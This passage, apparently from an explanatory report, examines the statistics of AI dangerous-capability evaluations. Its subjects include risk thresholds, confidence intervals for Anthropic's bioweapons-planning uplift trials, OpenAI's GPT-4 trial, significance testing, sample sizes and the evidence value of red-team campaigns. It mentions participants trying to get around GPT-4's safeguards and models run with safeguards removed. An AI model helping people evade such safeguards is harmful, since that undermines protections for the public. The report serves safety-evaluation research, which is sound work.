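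Risk models could at least make the disagreement more specific. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, find that many cyber thresholds are only weakly connected to evidence. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked variables in which each variable's probability depends on the ones that feed into it. For phishing, the inputs might include how convincing the model's messages are, how well it tailors them to a victim, how many an attacker can send, and how well defences work. Testers supply some of the probabilities from evaluations, and analysts add what they know about real attacks and update the network when new evidence arrives. Someone who thinks the final risk estimate is too high then has to point to the link that is wrong. But experts would still have to guess many of the inputs, and the network can't determine how much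 risk is acceptable.

### Comparing the estimate or a bound

Even with an agreed threshold, people can reach different verdicts if they compare different numbers with it. In a data-deduplication task by METR, a model has to write an efficient program that removes near-duplicate lines from a file. An attempt succeeds if it gets at least 80% on a score that penalises both missed duplicates and false matches. Anthropic's threshold was success in 20% of attempts, and a model below it would count as unable to do software work that takes people two to eight hours. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* has the result for the older model. The intervals here follow from the counts in the two cards:

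| Model | Successful attempts | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 30 | 13.3% | 3.8% to 30.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 29 | 27.6% | 12.7% to 47.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 of 46 | 32.6% | 19.5% to 48.0% |

An exact interval uses the binomial formula instead of an approximation. For Opus 4, the lower end is the true success rate at which 15 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which 15 or fewer would occur that rarely.

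Anthropic compared the observed rates with 20%, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below the threshold and the two newer models were above it. If declaring the capability present had required a lower bound above 20%, neither of the newer models would have qualified, and Opus 4 would have missed by half a percentage point. If ruling the capability out had required an upper bound below 20%, Anthropic couldn't have ruled it out in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With 30 attempts, that rule allows at most one success.

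A developer mainly worried about false clearance should compare the upper bound with the threshold, and one worried about false alarms should compare the lower bound. Comparing the observed rate gives no special protection against either error, since a model whose true rate is at the threshold will score above it about half the time. The rule must also fix the confidence level. A 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. If the rule allows 5% on the lower side alone, the lower bound for Opus 4 rises to about 21%, which is above the threshold.

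These intervals cover only the variation between attempts at a single task. They don't show how the models would do on other programming work, which could easily matter more.

### The bioweapons planning trial

The uplift trial for Opus 4 shows how much an evaluation's outcome can depend on these choices. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model would help someone plan a biological attack. Groups of 8 to 10 people, hired through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor, had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Participants could use any software but got no advice on how to use it. Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

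Anthropic judged that uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable and that uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk. For the earlier trial with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had preregistered an average score of 80% in the assisted group as a sign of dangerous capability, and had taken a score below 50% to suggest that several key steps were wrong. It then added the two ratios based on "further threat analysis" of what uplift would mean in a real-world trial. Anthropic adopted similar ratios for the written exercise to be conservative, even though such an exercise leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence.

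Such a ratio probably reflects how much total risk the developer will tolerate relative to the risk without AI. If the yearly risk of an attack without AI is R, and the model multiplies every attacker's chance of success by u, the risk becomes u × R. A developer that will tolerate a total risk of T can then accept uplift of up to T/R. If R is 1 in 1,000, for example, a limit of 2.8 means tolerating a risk of 2.8 in 1,000. Anthropic gives the ratios in the two cards but not the estimates behind them, so outsiders can't check whether 2.8 is cautious or lax.

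Ho and Berg noticed that the higher level, 5-fold uplift, would have required a score of 125%, because the control group scored 25%. If scores can't exceed 100%, which Anthropic doesn't state, the highest possible uplift was 4-fold, and even a model that gave everyone a perfect plan would have fallen short. Anthropic did add "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative, which may refer to the old 80% score. But the ceiling weakens the claim that carrying the ratios over was conservative, because uplift could be far higher in the real world, where very few novices would succeed without help.

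The groups scored as follows:

- Control group: 25% ± 13%
- With Sonnet 4: 42% ± 11%, an uplift of 1.70
- With Opus 4: 63% ± 13%, an uplift of 2.53

All participants made critical errors in their plans.

Anthropic doesn't explain in its account of the trial what the ± stands for. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much the participants differed from one another, or it could be half the width of a 95% interval for the group's average. For a rough interval on the ratio r of two averages m₁ and m₀, with standard errors s₁ and s₀, analysts can use

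r × e^(±1.96 × √((s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²))

If 13 is a standard deviation and each group had eight people, the standard error is 13/√8, or 4.6 points. If 13 is half of a 95% interval, the standard error is 13/1.96, or 6.6 points. The ratios then have these intervals:

| Meaning of the ± | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation between participants | 1.7 to 3.7 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Half of a 95% interval for the average | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |

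(If the ± were itself a standard error, the interval for Opus 4 would run from below 1 to above 7, and the trial would show hardly anything.)

The result for Opus 4 was below 2.8, so a rule based on the point estimate would have cleared it, but a rule based on the upper bound would not have, under either reading of the ±. For Sonnet 4, the verdict could depend on the reading, because the upper bound is below 2.8 under one and slightly above it under the other. A one-sided 95% bound would be just under 2.8 even under the less favourable reading. The Sonnet 4 group also used an earlier version of the model that was probably weaker than the one Anthropic released.

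Changing the marking rubric also changed the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's uplift was originally about 2.1, but fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. Anthropic kept the limit at 2.8. If the rubric affected Opus 4 in the same proportion, its uplift under the old rubric would have been about 3.5. Confirming that would require marking the plans again, but a limit chosen under one rubric may not suit another.

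Anthropic decided that Sonnet 4 did not meet the bar for ASL-3 and that the result for Opus 4 was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". It released Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, without declaring that the model had reached the capability threshold. Deloitte's expert red-teamers had also found substantially more risk in parts of the weapons pathway.

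That was a cautious decision, and the cost rule would support it for any large L. But it didn't really test the 2.8 limit, because a low uplift would probably not have changed what happened to Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put the new safeguards on its next most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them early.

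Few other developers had anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), which compares seven companies, lists a trial only for Anthropic, although Ho and Berg also mention one for Meta's Llama 3.

### Safety margins and early warnings

Anthropic's policy at the time required stronger safeguards when a model reached a capability threshold, and also when the company had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. The policy therefore included a safety margin but did not specify its size. Opus 4's uplift was about 10% below the limit, which Anthropic judged too close. A 20% margin, set in advance, would have put the rule-out level at 2.24 and removed the need to judge what counted as too close.

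A margin allows for things the sample doesn't contain, such as better prompts that users discover later. A confidence interval can't replace it, because the interval allows only for chance in the sample. Suppose the developer in the invented case expects attackers to raise the model's success rate by a quarter within six months. A model that solves 16% of tasks today would then reach the 20% threshold, so the developer should test against 16% instead. With the same 5% cap on false clearance, the developer could rule the capability out only if the model solved at most two of the 40 tasks, rather than three.

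Developers also need a margin because the next model may be much better than the current one. On the 42 software problems, the pass rate rose from 23% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40% with Opus 4. Another rise of that size would take the next model past the 50% threshold. A developer that needs one model generation to prepare should therefore set its alert at about 33%, a level that Opus 4 exceeded.

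Anthropic used the deduplication task and the software problems as an early warning of this kind. They were part of a "checkpoint" set below the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. Anthropic aimed to have its stricter security in place, or nearly so, and a better account of the dangers beyond the checkpoint by the time a model reached it.

An early warning can also trigger harder tests. For hacking, Anthropic planned to run its hardest challenges on Claude 3.7 Sonnet only if the model did well enough on medium ones across several categories, or if experts judged it a significant advance for unskilled attackers. The model solved 4 of 13 medium challenges, and Anthropic did not run the hardest ones. This approach saves money, but it relies on medium challenge results to predict how a model would do on the hardest ones.

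### Whether the scores measure the danger

Ho and Berg argue that scores like these may be a poor guide to the real risk, however carefully a developer handles the statistics. They reviewed eight AI companies' biological evaluations and found that models had rapidly saturated the public benchmarks, and that the companies described most other tests too vaguely for outsiders to judge. Sceptics about AI-assisted bioweapons also point to obstacles that written tests barely test, such as manual laboratory skill and access to equipment. Ho and Berg consider a low score reassuring but a high one highly ambiguous.

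This is a serious problem for a threshold based on uplift in planning. A model that makes success at planning 2.5 times as likely would make the whole attack 2.5 times as likely if the attack consisted of independent steps that must all succeed, but the steps are surely not independent. Many people who can do the laboratory work can already plan it, and a better plan doesn't help people who can't do the work. A rubric score also isn't a probability of success, since a plan can score 63% and still contain an error that would ruin the attempt.

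Anthropic accepts that written trials are imperfect proxies, but maintains they show that a model could plausibly help a non-expert more than the internet does. It also has some evidence about laboratory skill. In 2024 it ran a trial in which eight people carried out basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group. Anthropic takes this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many people think. The trial deserves little weight in either direction, because it had only eight participants, the protocols were easy, and the internet-only group did well enough to leave little room for uplift to show.

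Ho and Berg only partly agree with the sceptics. They note that virologists don't seem to rank manual skill far above other obstacles, and that quite a lot of people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the evaluations give no strong evidence that models enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but that nobody can rule it out, so Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. The cost rule also supports precaution, because when L is large, even a small p is enough to justify it. Under the same rule, if tests are saturated and every new model passes, the scores no longer change p, and the decision depends almost entirely on the developer's prior beliefs and its choice of L. Ho and Berg suggest harder evaluations, including laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, because running one for every new model may cost too much.

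## Statistical significance and its misuse

Reports of uplift trials often state only whether the difference between the groups was statistically significant, without comparing that difference with a threshold. A developer can then appear to have a decision rule without having decided how much uplift would be too much.

### What a p-value below 0.05 supports

*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) is the American Statistical Association's account of what p-values can and can't do. A small p-value is evidence against the null hypothesis or against another assumption behind the calculation, such as independence between runs. If the analysts fixed the analysis beforehand, a 5% significance threshold also caps the false-alarm rate at 5%.

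That 5% is not the share of alarms that are false. In *Redefine statistical significance*, Benjamin, Berger and colleagues (2017) approximate that share as

αφ / (αφ + (1 − β)(1 − φ))

Here φ is the share of tested cases in which the null hypothesis is true, α is the significance level and 1 − β is the power. Suppose 10 of every 11 models that a developer tests lack the capability. Even with perfect power, a third of the test's alarms would be false. The hypothetical 40-task test has only 42% power against a model that solves 30% of such tasks, and at that power more than half of the alarms would be false. A safety team might accept that many false alarms, but it shouldn't claim that a significant result makes the danger 95% certain.

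### Misreadings with small numbers and large ones

Suppose 5 of 25 people complete a task with the internet alone, and 10 of 25 complete it with a model's help. The p-value is about 0.12, and an analyst might wrongly report that the model had no effect. The 95% interval for the gain runs from −5 to +45 percentage points, so the result is consistent with both no benefit and a very large one. If the true rates were 20% and 40%, a trial of this size would reach significance only about a third of the time.

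The RAND Corporation, a research institute, seems to have treated a nonsignificant result as evidence of no effect. It asked 15 teams of three to plan a biological attack and gave some of them a chatbot. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that RAND found no significant difference and concluded that language models don't increase the risk of such an attack by a non-state group. Walsh objects that the trial covered only planning. With so few teams, the result doesn't support the conclusion even for planning.

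*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of people doing harmful tasks with AI models. For four of them, the only result given is "not significant", with no effect size. Readers can't tell from this whether the model made little difference or the test was too small to detect a larger one.

Very large samples create the opposite problem, because differences too small to matter can be statistically significant. Suppose a new model answers 20.5% of 100,000 questions correctly and its predecessor 20.0% of another 100,000. The p-value is about 0.005, but the 95% interval for the gain is 0.15 to 0.85 percentage points. If the developer had decided that gains below 5 points didn't matter, this highly significant result would be good evidence that the gain is too small to matter.

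A third mistake is to treat p-values of 0.049 and 0.051 as different findings. In two trials with a standard error of 10 points each, a gain of 19.7 points has a p-value of 0.049, and a gain of 19.5 points has a p-value of 0.051. Their 95% confidence intervals are nearly the same, at 0.1 to 39.3 points and −0.1 to 39.1 points, so this evidence does not justify releasing one model and restricting the other.

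Analysts make an error when they conclude that two models differ because only one of them had a significant gain. Suppose one model gains 25 points and another gains 10, each with a standard error of 10. The p-values are 0.01 and 0.32, but the difference between the models is 15 points with a standard error of about 14, which is not significant (p = 0.29).

### Questions that belong together

The usual formula for an error bar treats every question as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose a hacking test has 400 questions, ten on each of 40 simulated networks, and a model answers 30% of them correctly. The formula gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% interval of 25.5% to 34.5%, clearly above a threshold of 20%. But a model that misunderstands a network will probably get most of its ten questions wrong. The corrected, or clustered, standard error is roughly

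clustered error = ordinary error × √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of questions per network, and ρ is the correlation between answers about the same network. If ρ is 0.5, the error grows by a factor of 2.3 and the interval becomes 19.5% to 40.5%, so a result that looked like a rule-in falls in the grey zone. The 400 questions then carry about as much information as 73 independent ones.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes free software for calculating clustered standard errors, cites work by Evan Miller in which these could be more than three times as large as ordinary standard errors. The software estimates them by repeatedly drawing whole clusters at random, with replacement, and recomputing the score each time. Repeated attempts at one question also form a cluster, so a developer that runs 40 tasks ten times each has 40 clusters rather than 400 independent results.

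When two models answer the same questions, analysts can compare them more precisely by pairing the answers. Suppose a new model solves 120 of 200 tasks and its predecessor solves 106. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated gives a 7-point gain with a standard error of 4.9 points, which is not significant (p ≈ 0.16). But suppose both models solved the same 98 tasks, the new one alone solved 22, and the old one alone solved 8. The models differ only on those 30 tasks, and if they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8, in either direction, would have a probability of about 0.016. Pairing lowers the standard error of the gain to 2.7 points because tasks that are easy or hard for both models no longer add noise.

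Chandrahas also reanalysed a published ranking of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models, each 1.3 points or less, were not significant after correcting for the 36 possible comparisons. A paired analysis might have found fewer nonsignificant gaps, but Chandrahas couldn't run one because the individual answers weren't public. Chandrahas expects the method to show which differences in a ranking "are noise", but this repeats the first misreading, because a gap that isn't significant may still be real.

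### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

The best-known dispute over significance in AI safety began with OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024). OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4, then its leading model, made it easier to find information about biological threats than the internet did.

The study recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, and the other half also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard version and spent some of their time trying to get around its safeguards.

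Participants had up to five hours for five tasks, one for each stage of creating a threat, from the initial idea to release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and the marking scheme. Its experts marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing who had used the model. OpenAI also recorded how long people took and how hard they found the tasks.

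| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

The other three measures showed no clear trend. OpenAI treated an accuracy score of 8 or more as a level of increased concern. More people reached that level with GPT-4 on almost every task, but those differences weren't significant either.

OpenAI ran a separate test for each measure, task and group. If it ran 50 tests (OpenAI doesn't give the number), the usual 5% threshold would be expected to produce two or three false alarms. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. None of the results was significant after the correction, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". In a footnote, it acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant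 if it had tested only that measure and made no correction.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded that the finding in the footnote should have been the main result. In his view, the correction is for studies in which researchers test many unrelated ideas and report whatever they find. He argued that OpenAI didn't need it because it had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. Marcus guessed that the mistake was accidental but thought it had led OpenAI to understate the risk.

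Marcus is right that a test of one main outcome, chosen in advance, needs no correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI didn't name a main outcome among its five measures, and Marcus chose accuracy after the results were out. Accuracy is the natural choice, though someone worried about novel weapons might have chosen innovation, which showed no gain.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He points out that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and compares this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which happens once in 32 tries. But the same 50 people did all five tasks, so if the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, all five results would lean the same way. He also notes that 4 of 25 experts with the model succeeded at the formulation task, compared with 1 of 25 without it. A gap at least that large in the model's favour would arise by chance about 17%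 of the time, and he picked this comparison from ten.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have replied publicly, but it had already conceded much of the argument in its report. It warned that the trial could detect only very large effects, and that standard methods guard against false positives even though a false negative may be much worse here. Marcus asked for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test. Walsh, who doesn't take a side in the dispute, adds that the same differences could have been significant with many more participants.

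### What a smallest effect of concern would have changed

Both sides argued about whether the gain was above zero. If OpenAI had set a smallest effect of concern (the smallest gain that would change its decision), the conclusion would have depended mostly on the upper end of the confidence interval.

If the footnote refers to the experts and to a one-sided t-test, the kind OpenAI used, it gives enough information to estimate the 95% interval roughly. With 25 people per group, a gain of 0.88 is significant at 5% only if its standard error is at most about 0.52. The gain failed the corrected test, so its standard error is at least 0.25, even if OpenAI corrected for as many as 100 tests. The upper end of the interval is then between about 1.4 and 1.9 points.

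If OpenAI had set the smallest effect of concern at 2 points, it could have ruled out a worrying gain in accuracy for these tasks and this version of GPT-4. The result would have been in the grey zone if the threshold had been 1 point, and "at most a mild uplift" would have been too strong. The Bonferroni correction would not have changed either verdict, because neither depends on whether the gain was significantly above zero.

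Choosing the number would have been hard, and OpenAI admitted that it didn't know how large an increase would be dangerous. An average gain may also be the wrong measure. An average gain of 0.88 across 25 people adds up to 22 points. Everyone could have done slightly better, or three people could have gone from a score of 3 to a perfect 10. Marcus worries about the second case because one malicious expert who succeeds could be enough. A rule based on his concern would limit the rise in the share of people who score 8 or more.

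### The argument over cut-offs

Statisticians disagree about whether to use a cut-off. The American Statistical Association consulted more than two dozen experts for its 2016 statement, and they disagreed intensely on some points. The association still warned against basing scientific conclusions or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold. To keep the statement simple, it left out power and the types of error, which a developer most needs to consider before a safety test.

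Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the p-value cut-off for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. Results between the two levels would be called "suggestive". They calculated that a two-sided p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds of a real effect by only about 2.5 to 3.4. If those odds were 1 to 10 before the study, they are still about 3 to 1 against the effect afterward. In replication projects, results with p below 0.005 had replicated about twice as often as results between 0.005 and 0.05 (50% versus 24% in psychology, and 85% versus 44% in experimental economics). To keep power at 80% under the stricter cut-off, researchers would need samples about 70% larger.

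Critics answered that no single significance level suits every study, and that researchers should choose and justify one for each study. Benjamin and colleagues agree that the level should depend on the initial odds that an effect is real, the number of hypotheses, and the relative seriousness of false positives and false negatives, but they think readers benefit from a common default within a field.

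Other critics want to retire the label "significant" and have researchers report the estimate with its interval, treat the p-value as a continuous quantity, and discuss which effects the data do not rule out. That would prevent the first three misreadings, and it is surely the better way to describe what a study found. But a developer also has to decide whether to release the model, and that decision requires a threshold. If the rule doesn't set one, people will choose one after they have seen the result.

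The best argument for fixed cut-offs in safety testing is that setting them in advance stops developers from choosing how to interpret a result after they see it. Without a cut-off, a developer who wants to release a model can call a p-value of 0.06 "no evidence of uplift" and one of 0.04 "borderline", and both descriptions will sound reasonable. This argument holds even though any cut-off is arbitrary and models just on either side of it will be almost equally dangerous.

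A developer can still exploit a significance cut-off if the rule doesn't specify the sample size. When the null hypothesis is "no uplift" and a non-significant result permits release, testing fewer people improves the chance of release. The rule should therefore also fix the sample size, or require the upper bound of the confidence interval to be below the smallest effect of concern, which is harder to achieve with a small trial.

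### Choosing the error rates

The customary 5% significance level and 80% power cap false alarms at 5% but allow a 20% chance of missing a real effect. This suits fields where a false discovery does more harm than a missed one. In a test for dangerous uplift, missing a real effect may well be the more harmful error.

Take a trial with 25 people per group. Suppose a dangerous model would raise scores by 0.7 standard deviations and a harmless one would not raise them at all. Suppose also that the model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. As before, needless safeguards cost C, and leaving a dangerous model without them costs 19C. The expected cost of the two errors together is

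0.9 × α × C + 0.1 × β × 19C

where α is the false alarm rate and β is the false clearance rate for a dangerous model. For a one-sided test, a normal approximation gives these results:

| False alarm rate | False clearance rate | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (5% divided by 50 tests) | 73% | 1.39C |
| 0.5% | 54% | 1.03C |
| 5% | 20% | 0.43C |
| 20% | 5% | 0.28C |

Putting safeguards on every model without testing would cost 0.9C. With these numbers, that is better than running the trial and acting on the result at either the 0.5% level or a level corrected for 50 tests. This doesn't count against the proposal by Benjamin and colleagues, who state that it concerns standards of evidence, not of policy action. But a developer that adopted the 0.5% level because it sounds rigorous would clear a larger number of dangerous models.

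### How many people a trial needs

A developer can lower both the false-positive and false-negative rates only by collecting more or better data. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that uplift studies have at least 95% power at a 5% significance level for the smallest effect of safety concern, such as fivefold uplift. They also want researchers to preregister, to publish corrected and uncorrected p-values, and to follow a non-significant result with an equivalence test, which can provide positive evidence that the effect is within preset limits.

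Requiring 95% power at a 5% significance level has been described as inverting the usual priorities of behavioural science, but it only makes false positives and false negatives equally likely. It is still much stricter than the usual 80% power, and at the smallest effect of concern it cuts the false clearance rate from 20% to 5%.

For two success rates, p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, the approximate number of people per group is

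n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

For a two-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.96, and for 95% power z₂ is 1.645. Suppose 5% of novices succeed with the internet alone, so fivefold uplift means 25%. Then

n = 3.605² × (0.0475 + 0.1875) / 0.20² ≈ 76.3

which rounds up to 77 people per group, or 154 in all. (An exact calculation would probably ask for a few more, because so few people succeed in the control group.) With 25 per group, as in OpenAI's trial, the power would be only about 54%.

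The required number rises steeply as the uplift of concern gets smaller:

| Smallest uplift of concern | Success rates | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 5% and 25% | 47 | 77 |
| 2.8 times | 5% and 14% | 163 | 270 |
| 2 times | 5% and 10% | 432 | 715 |

A trial with 77 people per group would miss a doubling of the success rate almost four times out of five. A harder task also needs more people. If only 1% of the control group succeeds, detecting a fivefold uplift with 95% power requires 467 people per group.

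OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh. At that rate, five-hour sessions would cost about $77,000 for 154 people and $715,000 for the 1,430 needed to detect a doubling, excluding security, marking and staff. A large developer could afford that, but every participant also spends hours learning where to find information about biological weapons, which is partly why OpenAI kept its sample small.

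## Showing that a dangerous capability is absent

Few trials with human participants can recruit more than a few hundred people, but a developer can run an automated test thousands of times and look for positive evidence that a model's success rate is below p₀, the lowest rate that would worry the developer. The null hypothesis is that the true success rate is at least p₀, and the developer needs data to reject it. The stricter test of the invented model used this kind of null hypothesis and cleared the model only if it solved 3 or fewer of 40 tasks.

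In the invented case p₀ was 20%, but many threats require a much lower value. An attacker who succeeds 0.1% of the time and tries 1,000 companies has a 63% chance of breaking into at least one.

### The zero-success rule

The simplest rule clears a model only if it fails every attempt. If attempts are independent and the true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Among the rates that the null hypothesis allows, this chance is greatest at p₀, so a 5% cap on false clearance requires

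(1 − p₀)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p₀) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p₀) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p₀)

For a p₀ of 1%, the right-hand side is 298.07, so the developer needs 299 attempts. For 0.1%, it needs 2,995. For small rates, 3/p₀ is close enough. If all n attempts fail, the same formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) on the true rate. A model that solves none of 40 tasks could still have a true rate of 7.2%.

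This protection against false clearance has a price, because the rule also holds back models that are well below the threshold. With 299 attempts and no success allowed, a model with a true rate of 0.1% passes only about 74% of the time. The developer can improve those odds by running more attempts and tolerating a success or two. Each row here keeps the false clearance rate at 5% for a model that succeeds 1% of the time:

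| Successes allowed | Attempts needed | Model at 0.1% passes | Model at 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 39% |

The developer has to pick a row before it starts. If it runs 299 attempts, sees one success and then adds 174 more to qualify under the second row, the false clearance rate rises to about 7.6%. (Sequential tests allow for such extensions in advance.)

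In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact one-sided tests of this kind for any number of attempts and successes. They apply the tests to published results and find that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Only the abstract seems to be available, and it doesn't name the evaluations, so outsiders can't check the finding. It is easy to believe, though, because even thirty attempts without a success can't rule out a rate of 9%.

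If a developer tests ten capabilities at once, a Bonferroni correction raises the number of attempts needed to rule out a 1% success rate from 299 to 528 for each capability. This correction made it harder to raise an alarm in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, but here it makes it harder to clear a model, because the null hypothesis is reversed. The developer can skip the correction if release depends on ruling out all ten capabilities, because a model with any one of them would be released only if the test for that capability missed it. The correction is still needed if the developer drops safeguards separately for each capability it rules out.

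### How far a clean result should move the odds

The zero-success rule uses only the chance that a dangerous model produces a clean result. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares this with the chance that an acceptable model does. Let the dangerous model give harmful answers at a rate p_u and the acceptable one at a lower rate p_s. After n prompts without a harmful answer,

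odds of danger after = odds before × [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

The last factor is the likelihood ratio of the clean result. A ratio near 1 means that the result hardly matters. Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and takes the acceptable model to be half as harmful as the dangerous one:

| Harm rate of the dangerous model | Clean result if dangerous | Clean result if acceptable | Likelihood ratio | Chance of danger, starting from 50% |
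|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 59% | 77% | 0.77 | 44% |

If a dangerous model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1%, it would give about five on average, so seeing none would be surprising. If the rate is 0.1%, a dangerous model and a safe one would both usually give none, so seeing none barely changes the developer's estimate of how likely the model is to be dangerous.

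To bring the ratio down to a chosen level τ, the developer needs

n ≥ ln(τ) / ln[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]

A tenfold reduction in the odds takes 458 clean prompts at 1% and 4,602 at 0.1%. Kaur derives τ from the starting odds and how bad each error is, which is another form of the cost rule from the discussion of thresholds. If a false clearance is 19 times as bad as needless safeguards and the starting chance of danger is 20%, τ is 0.21. That requires 310 clean prompts at 1% and 3,114 at 0.1%.

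These figures depend on the assumption that the acceptable model is half as harmful. If it were completely harmless, a clean AdvBench run at the 1% rate would cut the odds by a factor of 186 instead of 14. At the 0.1% rate, the factor would still be only 1.7, so Kaur's conclusion about rare harms doesn't depend on this assumption.

Kaur then looks at eight public test suites with 250 to 2,100 prompts or questions. Seven have at least the 299 needed for a 1% rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. Kaur assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and two of the suites don't test for harmful answers, so the finding is only about the suites' size. Still, it shows that a developer can work out before running a test how strong the evidence from a clean result would be.

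In Kaur's comparison, getting either zero or one harmful answer in 520 favours the safer hypothesis, because both are fewer than would be expected at a 1% rate. Kaur's claim that the first result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as the second is therefore less striking than it sounds. A single reproducible success matters much more when testing for a capability than when estimating a rate, because it shows that the model can do the thing at all.

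### Why a high attack success rate isn't enough

Skilled red-teamers adapt to what the model does, so they don't send a fixed list of prompts. For them Kaur uses two probabilities: q₁, the chance that the procedure gets a harmful result from a dangerous model, and q₀, the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. A failed campaign multiplies the odds of danger by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With Kaur's illustrative numbers:

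| q₁ | q₀ | One failed campaign cuts the odds of danger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 9 |
| 90% | 85% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 1 (no change) |

All three procedures succeed equally often against dangerous models, but they differ in how often they also "succeed" against acceptable ones. These false successes could happen if the markers accept any confident answer full of laboratory terms. A developer that reports only a 90% attack success rate therefore hasn't shown that a failed attack is evidence of an acceptable model. If a procedure distinguishes well between dangerous and acceptable models, one failed campaign provides about as much evidence as 4,400 clean prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%.

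To measure q₁, testers need a positive control, which is a reference model they know has the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them. Measuring q₀ is harder still, because testers have to find a model they already know is acceptable.

Testers also have to count each campaign as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires another person to start again without shared notes.

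### Testing the independence assumption

Clustered questions weaken the zero-success rule too, because the formula (1 − p)^n holds only if the attempts are independent. Suppose a test has 300 prompts, ten from each of 30 templates. Kaur recommends a beta-binomial model for this situation, which lets the success rate vary from template to template. For a model with an average success rate of 1%, it gives these results:

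| Correlation within a template | False clearance with 300 prompts | Prompts needed for 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 430 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 1,030 |
| 1 | 74% | 2,990 |

When every attempt fails, testers can't tell from the results which row applies, because the failures look the same whether or not the prompts are closely related. They have to estimate the correlation from easier tasks or from a stronger model that solves some of the hard ones, or else assume a high value in advance. The easiest protection is to write more templates and fewer variants of each.

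Repeated runs of a task also form a cluster, so the number of distinct tasks limits what a test can show. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, had only eight test cases, and all of the measured gain came from one of them. A two-sided sign test, which counts the cases that favour each side, is significant at 5% only if at least six cases differ, all in the same direction.

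According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early model, reports harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, which gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for prompts. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't make clear how many of those were harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, so each of those four prompts could have produced between one and five harmful responses. The rate per response could therefore have been anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%.

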